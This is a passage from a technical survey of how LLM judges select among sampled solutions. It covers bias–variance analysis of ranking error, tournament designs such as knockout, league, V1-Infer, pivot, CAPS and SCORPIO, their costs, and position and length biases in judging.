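Each run of the procedure counts as 1 if it misranks the pair and 0 if it gets the order right. The ideal average is 0 and the actual average is $p_{ij}$, so the squared distance between them is $p_{ij}^2$. The variance of these values is $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, and the two terms add up to $p_{ij}$.

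The paper's first definition of ranking error divides only by the number of correct samples, but its description in words and its later formula both require dividing by the number of pairs. The tournament problem's pool had 45 correct and 83 incorrect samples, which makes 3,735 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sample. Dividing by 45 would allow an "error rate" of up to 83.

| Chance of misranking the pair | Squared bias | Variance | Systematic share of the error |
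|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |

A judge's verdicts have the same variance whether its probability of error is 0.1 or 0.9, because it is equally consistent in both cases. At 0.9 it is consistently wrong, so a ranking that barely changes between runs is not evidence that it is correct.

This measure counts a tie as a misranking. If a judge always gives both samples a 10, then $p_{ij}=1$ and the whole error counts as systematic, although breaking the tie with a coin toss would pick the correct sample half the time. This makes saturated judges look worse than they are, and it may explain part of the extra systematic error that Buvanesh and colleagues found in pointwise scoring.

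The measure also gives every pair the same weight, while selection depends only on the top of the ranking. If one wrong sample in the tournament problem outranked all 45 correct ones, and every other pair was in the right order, the ranking error would be only 1.2%, but the procedure would return a wrong answer.

### Why averaging can lower the measured bias

In practice, averaging reduces the variance and, at first, the squared bias too. Both terms depend on $p_{ij}$, which averaging changes.

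In the invented pool of eight samples, the judge's average grade was 9.6 for y1, which is correct, and 8.0 for y2, which is incorrect. But y2 got a 10 half the time. With one random grade each, y2 scores at least as high as y1 in 56% of trials, so the squared bias is 0.31 and the variance is 0.25. With ten grades averaged for each sample, that chance drops to about 3%, and the squared bias is below 0.001. Averaging doesn't change the judge's underlying preference for y1, but it reduces the noise that hides this preference in single grades.

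Averaging more grades makes the wrong choice more likely when the incorrect sample has the higher average grade. Suppose the correct sample leads by one point on average in eight of ten pairs and trails by one point on average in the other two, and each grade has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.

| Grades averaged per sample | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
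| 1 | 0.186 | 0.231 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.344 |
| 16 | 0.175 | 0.072 | 0.247 |
| 64 | 0.199 | 0.002 | 0.201 |

Averaging more judgments first lowers the squared bias, as the eight good pairs settle into the right order, and later raises it, as the two bad pairs settle into the wrong order. The ranking error keeps falling but cannot get below 0.2, because averaging cannot correct those two pairs out of ten.

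### Where more judging stops helping

Buvanesh and colleagues tested two models on mathematics, programs and puzzles, using up to 20 rounds of joint grading in random groups of four. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times to estimate each $p_{ij}$. Squaring an estimate from only 20 repetitions makes the bias look too large, so they corrected for this.

The variance fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The variance of an average grade falls faster, as $1/M$, and the invented grading model suggests a reason for the difference. The standard deviation of each average grade shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so only pairs with nearly equal average grades still change order between runs. If the gaps between samples are spread fairly evenly, the number of such pairs shrinks at the same rate.

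The squared bias soon flattened out. Between 10 and 20 rounds it changed by at most 8%, while the variance fell by 19% to 28%. By round 20, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and task. Extending the fitted curve to unlimited rounds raised that share to an estimated 91% to 99%.

The last estimate is less dramatic than it sounds, because a very good judge could have the same systematic share as a poor one. In the invented model, that share approaches 100% for any judge that misranks some pairs on average, as the noise disappears. The amount of error left over is more informative. After 20 rounds of judging its own samples, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of correct–incorrect pairs on the mathematics contest and 23% on the programming problems.

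That remaining error helps explain the average gap of 14.3 points to pass@128, mentioned at the start, that further judging could not close.

The gap also grew with the size of the pool. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, tournament selection ended about 5 points below pass@8 and about 11 points below pass@128. A likely reason is that larger pools raise pass@N mainly by adding problems on which only one or two samples are correct. When only one of 128 samples is correct, the judge will choose a wrong one if it overrates any of the other 127 by enough. If the errors $b_i$ follow a normal distribution, the largest of 8 is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 128 is about 2.6 above.

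A much stronger model had the same problem. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark of long computer tasks, and grade them in groups of four. The variance of its grades kept falling with more rounds of grading, but the systematic error levelled off, and selection accuracy stalled about 9 points below pass@8. The judge read summaries of the attempts, so some of this error may come from details the summaries left out, which repeated grading would not recover.

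## Turning comparisons into one winner

A pool of 16 samples contains 120 possible pairs, and having a judge read two full solutions 120 times for every question is impractical for most users. Choosing by comparison therefore means deciding which pairs the judge will compare and how to pick a winner from its verdicts.

### Round robins and knockouts

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair once, and the sample with the most wins becomes the answer. This takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ samples, or 8,128 for a pool of 128. The comparisons don't depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time.

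A knockout pairs up the samples, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one is left. Every match eliminates one sample, so $N$ samples need only $N-1$ matches. But the matches must run in rounds (four for 16 samples, seven for 128), and one wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct sample. A common protection is to repeat each comparison $K$ times and take the majority verdict, which raises the total to $K(N-1)$ calls.

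### When a knockout is sure to work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout can get as close to certain success as one likes if two conditions hold for the question. The model must write a correct sample with some probability $p_{\text{gen}}>0$. The judge must also pick the correct sample with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}}>\tfrac12$ in every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect sample. Then

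$$P(\text{wrong answer})\le(1-p_{\text{gen}})^N+\lceil\log_2N\rceil\,e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-1/2)^2}.$$

The first term is the chance that the pool has no correct sample. The second comes from following one correct sample through the bracket. If it meets another correct sample, a correct one advances whatever the judge decides, and if it meets an incorrect one, the exponential is an upper bound on the chance that most of the $K$ verdicts are wrong. Adding this bound over the $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ rounds gives the second term.

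This bound is very loose. With $p_{\text{gen}}=0.2$, $p_{\text{comp}}=0.8$, 16 samples and one comparison per match, the second term is about 3.3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Repeating every match 32 times lowers the whole bound to about 4%, but takes 480 comparisons.

A second result covers the case where $K$ stays fixed and only the pool grows. Suppose the judge is right about every correct–incorrect pair with the same probability $c$, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a sample still in the knockout after round $i$ is correct. A match has two correct samples with probability $p_i^2$ and one of each with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so

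$$p_{i+1}=p_i^2+2c\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

If 20% of samples are correct ($p_0=0.2$) and the judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time ($c=0.8$), single comparisons give a correct winner 71% of the time with 16 samples and 96% with 128. Once failures are rare, each doubling of the pool multiplies the failure rate by about $2(1-c)$, which is 0.4 here. Adding samples is therefore enough to keep lowering the failure rate, even if the judge never repeats a comparison.

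By the same formula, when $c$ is below one half, the winner is correct less often than an answer picked at random. With $c=0.4$, a pool of 16 produces a correct winner only 9.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Repeating each match 11 times lowers this to 1.8%, because the majority of 11 comparisons is wrong more often than a single comparison.

The condition also has to hold for every pair. If the judge prefers even one kind of wrong answer to a correct one, the guarantee fails, however accurate the judge is on other pairs. A larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer.

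A judge's average accuracy is not enough to show whether the condition holds. Lin and colleagues measured how often the judge in Singh and colleagues' tournament picked the correct sample from mixed pairs, which contain one correct and one incorrect sample. They reported figures between 70% and 80% for programming. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked correctly only 33% of the time, yet the tournament still raised its accuracy on the contest from 43.7% to 53.3%. One possible reason is that a few problems with many mixed pairs dominated the average. A judge can be consistently wrong on those problems and still choose well on the others.

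### Average results in a league

Chen and colleagues also analysed a league, in which a loss does not eliminate a sample. The judge compares each sample with $K$ opponents drawn at random from the pool, and the sample with the highest average win rate becomes the answer. This takes $NK$ comparisons, which can all run at once.

A league can pick the correct answer when a knockout does not. Suppose a model's samples fall into three kinds, and the judge usually prefers the wrong answer B to the correct answer A.

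| Kind of sample | Share of samples | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 66% |
| B (wrong) | 20% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| C (wrong) | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 38% |

A has the highest average win rate because it does well against C, the most common answer. With enough comparisons and a large enough pool, the league will return A. A knockout returns A 53% of the time with 16 samples but 34% with 128, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as the number of samples grows. This happens because the early rounds remove most of the C samples, and A then has to face B.

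The league's guarantee requires only that the model sometimes writes a correct sample whose average win rate, against the model's own typical output, is higher than that of every incorrect sample. If such "strong" correct samples appear with probability $p_{\text{cs}}$ and lead by at least $\Delta$, then

$$P(\text{wrong answer})\le(1-p_{\text{cs}})^N+2Ne^{-K\Delta^2/8}+2Ne^{-(N-1)\Delta^2/8}.$$

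The last two terms cover the risk that the measured win rates are misleading, either because each sample was compared with too few opponents or because the pool was not typical of the model. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.10. By this formula, bringing the failure rate below 10% would require about 10,700 samples, each compared with about as many opponents. The formula shows that the league's failure rate becomes low with enough samples and opponents, but it doesn't help in choosing a practical budget.

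The league can also fail where a knockout works. Suppose 10% of samples are correct and beat every wrong answer 60% of the time. Another 20% all give the same wrong answer, which always beats the remaining 70%, which are also wrong. That answer has an average win rate of 84%, compared with 59% for the correct one, because it always beats the other wrong answers. The league would choose it, while a large enough knockout would almost always end with a correct sample. Chen and colleagues point out that neither condition implies the other.

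### V1-Infer

In their tests, Singh and colleagues used a two-phase tournament called V1-Infer, which normally makes 48 comparisons for 16 samples.

The first phase runs until every sample has been compared with at least two others. It pairs the samples at random, then pairs each one with a new one whose score so far is as close as possible. This takes about 16 of the 48 comparisons.

The second phase uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments, where players meet others with similar results. It sorts the samples by score and pairs each with another no more than eight places below it. The judge compares the pairs, and the scores are updated before the next round. The remaining 32 comparisons are enough for about four rounds.

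If samples $i$ and $j$ receive grades $r_i$ and $r_j$ in a comparison, that comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij}=\max\!\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,0.1\right),$$

and a sample's score is its weighted share of wins,

$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A sample that wins once by 10 to 2 and loses twice by 6 to 5 scores 0.8, even though it lost two of its three comparisons.

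The weights help if large margins are more reliable than small ones. If they aren't, one confident mistake can badly skew the result, because a wrong verdict by eight points counts as much as eight correct verdicts by one point.

### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by measuring most samples against a few leaders, which they call pivots. Their probabilistic pivot tournament has three steps:

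1. The procedure arranges the samples in a random ring, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours. Every sample appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position should roughly cancel.
2. The $k$ samples with the best average results become the pivots.
3. The judge compares every other sample with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.

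The total is

$$N+k(N-k)+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 45 for 16 samples and two pivots. The saving depends on having a large pool. Kwok and colleagues used five samples per task in one of their main tests, and with two pivots that would take 12 comparisons, more than the 10 in a round robin, because some pairs meet twice.

Instead of recording a win or a loss, the method turns the two mean grades into a probability. With grades $R_i$ and $R_j$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, sample $i$ receives

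$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

of a win and sample $j$ receives the rest. Even the largest possible lead earns only 0.73 of a win, so a narrow verdict barely affects the ranking. The sample with the highest average over all its comparisons becomes the answer.

Averaging stops the pivots from winning just because they are compared more often, but they are still compared with weaker samples on average. With 16 samples and two pivots, each pivot has 17 comparisons, mostly with ordinary samples. Every other sample has four, two of them with the pivots. Suppose both pivots deserve a grade of 0.80, a sample that narrowly missed becoming a pivot deserves 0.85, and the other 13 deserve 0.50. Even if the judge grades perfectly after the pivots are chosen, each pivot averages about 0.565 and the better sample about 0.550, so a pivot wins. The ring therefore matters a great deal, even though it gives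 each sample only two comparisons.

On a test with 20 attempts per task, Kwok and colleagues found that the pivot tournament chose better than V1-Infer with fewer comparisons, and that adding pivots helped. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge 128 of its own samples, and compared the pivot tournament with their own method, which grades samples in random groups. Their method was 8 percentage points more accurate on the Harvard–MIT contest, a difference of two to three problems out of 30. On programming tasks, the two methods were equally accurate, but the pivot tournament used 1.5 times as much compute.

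### CAPS

The cascade that Lin and colleagues tested is called CAPS. With 16 samples, it runs as follows:

1. A program merges samples that have the same final answer, or the same structure if they are computer programs, and keeps the longest of each group.
2. The judge compares eight pairs of excerpts and keeps the winners. An excerpt is roughly the first 20 lines of a program, or a final answer with about 300 tokens of reasoning.
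3. The judge compares the eight survivors in four pairs, this time reading the full solutions.
4. The four finalists play a round robin of six comparisons, and the one with the largest confidence-weighted share of wins becomes the answer.

The excerpt stage is the riskiest because a program may start well and go wrong on line 30, or a correct one may start oddly. CAPS therefore lets one eliminated sample back in if its score was close to the weakest finalist's, which adds four comparisons. It did so on 10–15% of problems. Without this step, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 2.3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and by 0.6 points on CodeContests.

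When the judge read full solutions at every stage, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on both benchmarks. Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes about four times as much compute as normal CAPS, but based on their figures for tokens per comparison, the increase seems much smaller, from about 93,000 tokens to 153,000. Even that is a large increase for a gain of less than one extra problem in 131.

They suggest measuring the judge's accuracy on some solved problems before using the cascade, both with excerpts and with full solutions. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct judged 82.4% of pairs correctly in V1-Infer and 73.5% in CAPS, and CAPS solved fewer problems. On an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, its accuracy was 69.8% in V1-Infer and 79.0% in CAPS, and CAPS solved more.

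Reading less of a program is unlikely to make a judge more accurate, so excerpts probably don't explain that second result. The two methods also compare different pairs, and V1-Infer is designed to pick close ones. A fair check would use the same pairs for both methods.

### SCORPIO

In SCORPIO ("Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions"), Buvanesh and colleagues have the model grade the $N$ samples jointly in random groups of four. After $M$ rounds, each with new groups, the sample with the highest average grade becomes the answer. This takes $MN/4$ calls and needs no bracket or running score.

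Groups of four quickly compare each sample with many others. In a pool of 16, each round compares a sample with three of the other 15. After six rounds, it has been compared with about 11 of them on average, while six comparisons in V1-Infer cover six at most. In a pool of 128, six rounds cover at most 18 of the other 127.

No round depends on the results of another, so all the calls can run at once. But SCORPIO spends as much effort on obviously bad samples as on the leaders.

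### What 16 samples cost

The table uses the lengths given earlier, which Lin and colleagues measured for solutions, excerpts and instructions. The last column shows how many batches must run one after another, including the first, because each later batch depends on earlier verdicts.

| Method | Calls | Tokens the judge reads | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade per sample, for comparison | 16 | 72,000 | 1 |
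| Knockout, one comparison per match | 15 | 128,000 | 4 |
| Knockout, five comparisons per match | 75 | 638,000 | 4 |
| Round robin | 120 | 1,020,000 | 1 |
| League, three opponents each | 48 | 408,000 | 1 |
| V1-Infer | 48 | 408,000 | about 6 |
| Pivot tournament, two pivots | 45 | 383,000 | 2 |
| CAPS, without readmission | 18 | 93,000 | 3 |
| SCORPIO, three rounds | 12 | 198,000 | 1 |
| SCORPIO, six rounds | 24 | 396,000 | 1 |

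The count of 45 calls for the pivot tournament assumes one call per comparison, but Kwok and colleagues usually repeated each comparison eight times for each of three criteria, which would raise the total to 1,080.

The table also omits the tokens the judge writes, which can cost more than the tokens it reads. Buvanesh and colleagues used prices of \$0.03 per million tokens read and \$0.10 per million written for GPT-OSS-20B. If the judge writes 5,000 tokens per call, V1-Infer costs about 3.6 cents per question and six rounds of SCORPIO about 2.4 cents, although the judge reads almost the same amount in both. The difference would shrink if the judge wrote more when discussing four solutions.

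### Should similar samples meet?

V1-Infer pairs samples with similar scores, while SCORPIO groups them at random. Each method has an experiment supporting it, and CAPS adds a third set of results.

| Study | Pool | Judging budget | How random pairing produced a winner | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 16 | 48 comparisons | probably the weighted share of wins | selection accuracy | similar pairs 76.3%, random pairs 72.5% |
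| Buvanesh and colleagues | 128 | up to the cost of three grades per sample | average grade | ranking error | random pairs had less noise; systematic error varied |
| Lin and colleagues | 16 | 48 comparisons | weighted share of wins | selection accuracy | random pairs 1.1 to 1.6 points below the first sample |

Singh and colleagues got this result with GPT-OSS-20B on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, so the lead is five problems. Suppose the two versions differed on only those five problems and similar pairing won them all. Five fair coin flips would all land the same way one time in 16. If the versions differed on more problems, the evidence is even weaker.

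Buvanesh and colleagues used the same model on the same programming problems and on the Harvard–MIT contest. To remove the effect of group size, they compared V1-Infer with a version of SCORPIO that put only two samples in each call. Random pairing reduced noise faster on both benchmarks. Systematic error was lower for V1-Infer on programs and for SCORPIO on mathematics. At higher budgets, SCORPIO's overall ranking error was similar to V1-Infer's or lower.

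This test changed the scoring rule as well as the pairing. V1-Infer ranked samples by weighted wins and SCORPIO by average grades, which could account for some of the difference. A sample's share of wins depends heavily on its opponents, more than its average grade does, and random pairing can give it several weak ones.

The two studies also measured different things. Ranking error counts misordered pairs even near the bottom of a list of 128, while any advantage of V1-Infer should appear in the choice of winner. But V1-Infer and SCORPIO with groups of four reached similar peak accuracy on programs.

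Singh and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to justify pairing samples of similar quality. If one sample beats another with probability $p$, the information that one verdict gives about the gap between them is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. The variance of the verdict is also $p(1-p)$. Close matches therefore give the most information about the gap but also produce the most disagreement between repeated runs, so both findings could follow from the same property.

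Pairing similarly convincing solutions might also lower systematic error, because comparing a convincing wrong solution with convincing correct ones may expose its mistake. In a large pool with few correct samples, random pairing might never produce that comparison. However, GPT-OSS-20B showed no such advantage on mathematics.

Lin and colleagues report the results most favourable to careful pairing, but these are also the hardest to believe. In three settings, picking an answer with 48 random comparisons was slightly less accurate than taking the first sample, while V1-Infer gained 7.6 to 9.2 points. Random comparisons should have helped more, as in the Qwen3-14B test above, so something in the procedure other than the random pairing may be at fault.

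CAPS pairs the strongest samples with the weakest, on the assumption that an excerpt is enough to choose between samples of very different quality. When Lin and colleagues used random pairs in the excerpt stage instead, Qwen3-14B's score fell by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 2.1 on CodeContests. This loss is difficult to explain, because at that stage CAPS ranks samples only by how many duplicates they have. Programs almost never have duplicates, so the original pairs were already close to random.

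The studies make a reasonable case for similar pairing when the pool is small, comparisons are few and the winner is chosen by its share of wins. They give no good reason to add it to a method that averages grades over several random groups. Testing both pairing rules with both scoring rules on the same pools would be much more conclusive.

### Comparing one aspect at a time

In the knockout from *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, verifiers vote on each match, each judging one aspect, such as logical soundness or use of units. A verifier may abstain, and a coin toss breaks ties.

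In one match, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the digits 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution fixed the position of the 7 and found 8 arrangements. The other multiplied that count by the seven possible positions of the 7 and correctly got 56. Four of the five verifiers preferred the second solution, and the fifth, which checked units, abstained.

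Users can also add an aspect, such as brevity, and give it extra weight without generating new samples. In the tests, this shifted the choice towards shorter mathematics solutions and more aggressive chess moves. A knockout with one general-purpose judge and the same budget did worse than the version with aspects.

Each verifier judges every pair in both orders, so a vote takes two calls. A knockout of eight samples needs 14 calls per verifier, compared with eight if each verifier approves or rejects every sample separately. The earlier comparison with that method counted only votes, so it understated how much computation the knockout needs.

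### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Comparisons do not always produce a consistent order, and the simplest cause is noise. If a judge has a clear order for three samples but gets each pair wrong 20% of the time, the three verdicts form a cycle 16% of the time. A round robin of 16 samples contains 560 groups of three, so such a judge would produce about 90 cycles on average.

Repeating comparisons removes most cycles of this kind, but others can survive any number of repeats. Suppose three verifiers rank three solutions by different aspects:

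| Aspect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Each of the three verifiers ranks the answers consistently, but their majority votes form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single judge can also produce a cycle if it gives weight to whichever difference stands out in each pair.

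A cycle is harmless if its samples are all correct or all incorrect. If it contains both kinds, an incorrect sample must have beaten a correct one, so at least one verdict was a mistake, but the cycle doesn't show which.

A knockout hides the problem because it produces a winner even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If these are the last three samples and A plays B first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever sample sits out the first match wins, so the draw decides the result. The aspect-by-aspect tournament has the same weakness.

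In a round robin, the three samples tie if they have the same results against the rest of the pool, and the method then needs a tie-break. Usually those results differ and separate the three, but this helps only if the results reflect correctness.

V1-Infer uses the margins of victory to break a cycle. If A beats B by 10 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 6, and C beats A by 6 to 5, then A scores 0.875, B 0.125 and C 0.5. The pivot tournament also favours the sample with the most decisive results, though its pivots face easier opponents. Among CAPS finalists, the judge's stated confidence can break the cycle. If it doesn't, CAPS uses scores from earlier rounds, then the number of duplicates, then picks at random.

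SCORPIO cannot end with a cycle because every sample has one average grade, and numbers can always be ordered. Any inconsistency between groups becomes part of those averages.

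## Effects of order and length

When a model compares two samples, their order in the prompt can change its verdict. A ranking method can spread the advantage from position evenly across the samples or cancel it, though this sometimes takes extra model calls. The effect of length is harder to remove, because reordering the samples doesn't change how long they are.

### A bonus for one place

Suppose one sample deserves a lead of $q$ points over another, and the judge adds $b$ points to the lead of whichever comes first. (For a judge that favours the second place, $b$ is negative.) Measured as the margin in favour of the first place, the verdicts in the two orders are

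$$v_1=q+b,\qquad v_2=-q+b,$$

so half their difference gives $q$ and half their sum gives $b$. The idea is older than language models. As *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting model judges, points out, statisticians were adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model by the 1970s.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured $b$ for three recent models on a scale from −2 to +2. It was about −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second place, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which favoured the first. When given two copies of the same response, Nemotron judged them tied only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly preferred the first copy. The other two models gave a tie at least 95.8% of the time, perhaps because a bias of a third of a point is too small to change a verdict given in whole points. All three models had to answer without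 reasoning, so the bias may be different for a judge that writes out its reasoning first.

A shift like this matters mainly when the two answers are close in quality. The table is based on the assumptions that the answer shown first gets a 1-point bonus and that each comparison has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Real lead of the better sample | It wins when placed first | It wins when placed second |
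|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 77% | 40% |
| 2 points | 93% | 69% |
| 6 points | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Close comparisons become more common as a tournament goes on. For example, a pool of eight might contain four convincing samples and four weak ones, with about 6 points between the two kinds and about half a point between samples of the same kind. Only 12 of the 28 possible pairs are close, but in a knockout with a random draw, two convincing samples meet in the final about 97% of the time. If one of them is wrong, the order in which the prompt lists them can easily decide the answer.

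Landesberg's comparisons with GPT-5 are consistent with this. GPT-5 picked the better answer 66.3% of the time when the real gap between the answers was small and 94.1% when it was large.

### How often the verdict changes

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had four small open models judge pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs came from JudgeBench, which contains hard pairs with a known better response, and MT-Bench, which contains answers to more ordinary chatbot requests.

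| Judge | Verdicts that changed on JudgeBench | Verdicts that changed on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

All four judges changed their verdicts more often on the harder set, as one would expect if order mostly decides close calls. These rates may reflect more than a preference for one position, though. The judges always picked their most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gave the same verdict, but any change to the prompt could have tipped a close call.

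On JudgeBench, the verdicts from the first order were right for 47–51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped when the order was reversed, and for 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict didn't. Accuracy on flipped pairs averages 50% over both orders by definition, because exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The second figure is the more useful warning, because the judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs even when both orders gave the same verdict.

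Larger models also change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the share of inconsistent verdicts was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which mostly older models chose between two texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices in a run, with a median of 40%. The preference for one position also varied between runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

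The position a judge favours depends on the model. On a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order alone determined Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 795 pairs, and the model chose the second position in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second position in 68 such pairs and the first in 38.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* measured the effect of order in pools written by a single model, the relevant case here. GPT-5-mini chose the first solution only 32–36% of the time when it compared GPT-5.2's solutions, but 68% of the time when it compared Qwen3-8B's solutions on Harvard–MIT contest problems. So it isn't safe to measure a judge's position bias on one set of samples and apply the same correction everywhere.

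The order of the criteria in the instructions can affect the result even in pointwise scoring. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order instead of keeping it fixed changed the top-ranked response on 15–41% of prompts.

### Longer lists

Position bias often gets worse as the list grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models chose options nearer the front of the list as the number of options increased, although the correct options were spread evenly. Reversing the option numbers did not remove the effect, so the models were not simply favouring low numbers.

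*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measured how stable film rankings were when the films were presented in a different order. The score fell from 0.67 with 10 films to 0.55 with 20. Iterative selection, which builds the ranking step by step, scored higher, at 0.75 with 10 films and 0.69 with 30.

In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing from small groups of images picked the first one 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly. Its choice changed with the order of the images on 54% of prompts. Replacing the letter labels with arbitrary codes made both figures worse.

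The order of responses in a short list has little effect on some judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), models ranked five responses at a time, shown in a new random order for each call. They ranked the response in each position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect.

### What the remedies buy

The safest remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the margins. If the bonus an answer gets from its position is constant, it cancels exactly, and averaging two calls also reduces ordinary noise. This takes twice as many calls, so a budget of 48 comparisons covers only 24 pairs. The bonus doesn't fully cancel if a grade reaches the top of the scale, because part of it is lost in one order but not in the other.

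Many procedures keep only the winner from each order and count a disagreement as a tie, which discards the margins. If a sample wins 9 to 4 in one order and loses 6 to 7 in the other, averaging the scores puts it two points ahead, but the tie rule treats the two samples as equal.

In a knockout, somebody then has to break the tie, and a coin toss wastes the second call. Suppose the better sample wins with probability $p_1$ when it comes first and $p_2$ when it comes second. With both orders and a coin toss after a disagreement, its chance of advancing is

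$$p_1p_2+\tfrac12\big[p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big]=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},$$

which is exactly its chance after one comparison in random order. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a bonus of 1 point and noise of 2.

| Procedure | Calls | Better sample wins, lead of 0.5 | Better sample wins, lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, random order | 1 | 59% | 81% |
| Both orders, coin toss if the winners differ | 2 | 59% | 81% |
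| Two comparisons in the same random order, averaged | 2 | 61% | 87% |
| Both orders, margins averaged | 2 | 64% | 92% |

Each aspect verifier in the knockout mentioned above uses the coin-toss rule. Its vote is therefore no more accurate on average than a vote from a single call with the answers in random order, which takes half the compute.

Disagreement between orders is still a useful warning that the judge's choice may be unreliable. In the image test, the judge beat random selection by 0.047 on the study's quality measure over all prompts, and by 0.123 on the 46% of prompts where every order gave the same choice. Those prompts contributed 0.057 (46% of 0.123) to the overall average, more than the entire 0.047 gain, so the judge apparently did no better than chance on the rest. A system could send the prompts where orders disagree to a stronger judge or make more calls on them.

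It may also be possible to spot risky pairs before making the second call. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier rated the pair that would flip as riskier 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did not test how many calls this would save.

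The ring at the start of the pivot tournament gives every sample one turn in each place without extra calls. The shift would cancel exactly if the bonuses were constant and the margins were averaged. Kwok and colleagues average win probabilities instead, and claim only that it cancels on average. The shift can still hurt a sample that gets the bonus against a weak opponent it would have beaten anyway, then faces a close rival from the worse place. The comparisons after the ring also need balancing.

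Randomizing the order over repeated groups also has little downside. It gives every sample the same expected bonus, but some samples still land in good positions more often by chance. Suppose position adds or subtracts half a point, and the other noise in a grade has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of one grade rises from 4 to 4.25. After six rounds, the standard deviation of a sample's average grade is 0.84 instead of 0.82, a difference hardly worth extra calls to remove. Rotating the samples so that each gets every position equally often would remove it without extra calls, again assuming constant bonuses.

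A fixed order is much worse, because repeating the comparisons averages out random noise but not the bias toward a position. Gondara and colleagues ran a round robin in which the earlier-listed response always came first. If order had no effect, the response in each of the four positions should have won about 25% of the time. Nemotron chose the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time.

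### Length stays with the sample

Swapping or rotating the samples, or repeating the judgment, does not correct a judge's tendency to overrate long samples, because that error depends on a sample's length and not its position. In pointwise scoring, length can raise or lower the grade directly. In a comparison, the judge also sees a shorter or longer alternative, which can make the difference in length more noticeable.

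Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this by rewriting the response that a judge model had ranked lower. The new version was wordier and more academic but kept the same facts, including any errors. Averaged over four open models, the rewrite reversed the preference in 35.2% of cases when the judge compared the responses and in 9.25% when it scored them separately. The rewriting instructions asked for technical vocabulary and complex sentences, so the test combines the effects of wordiness and tone.

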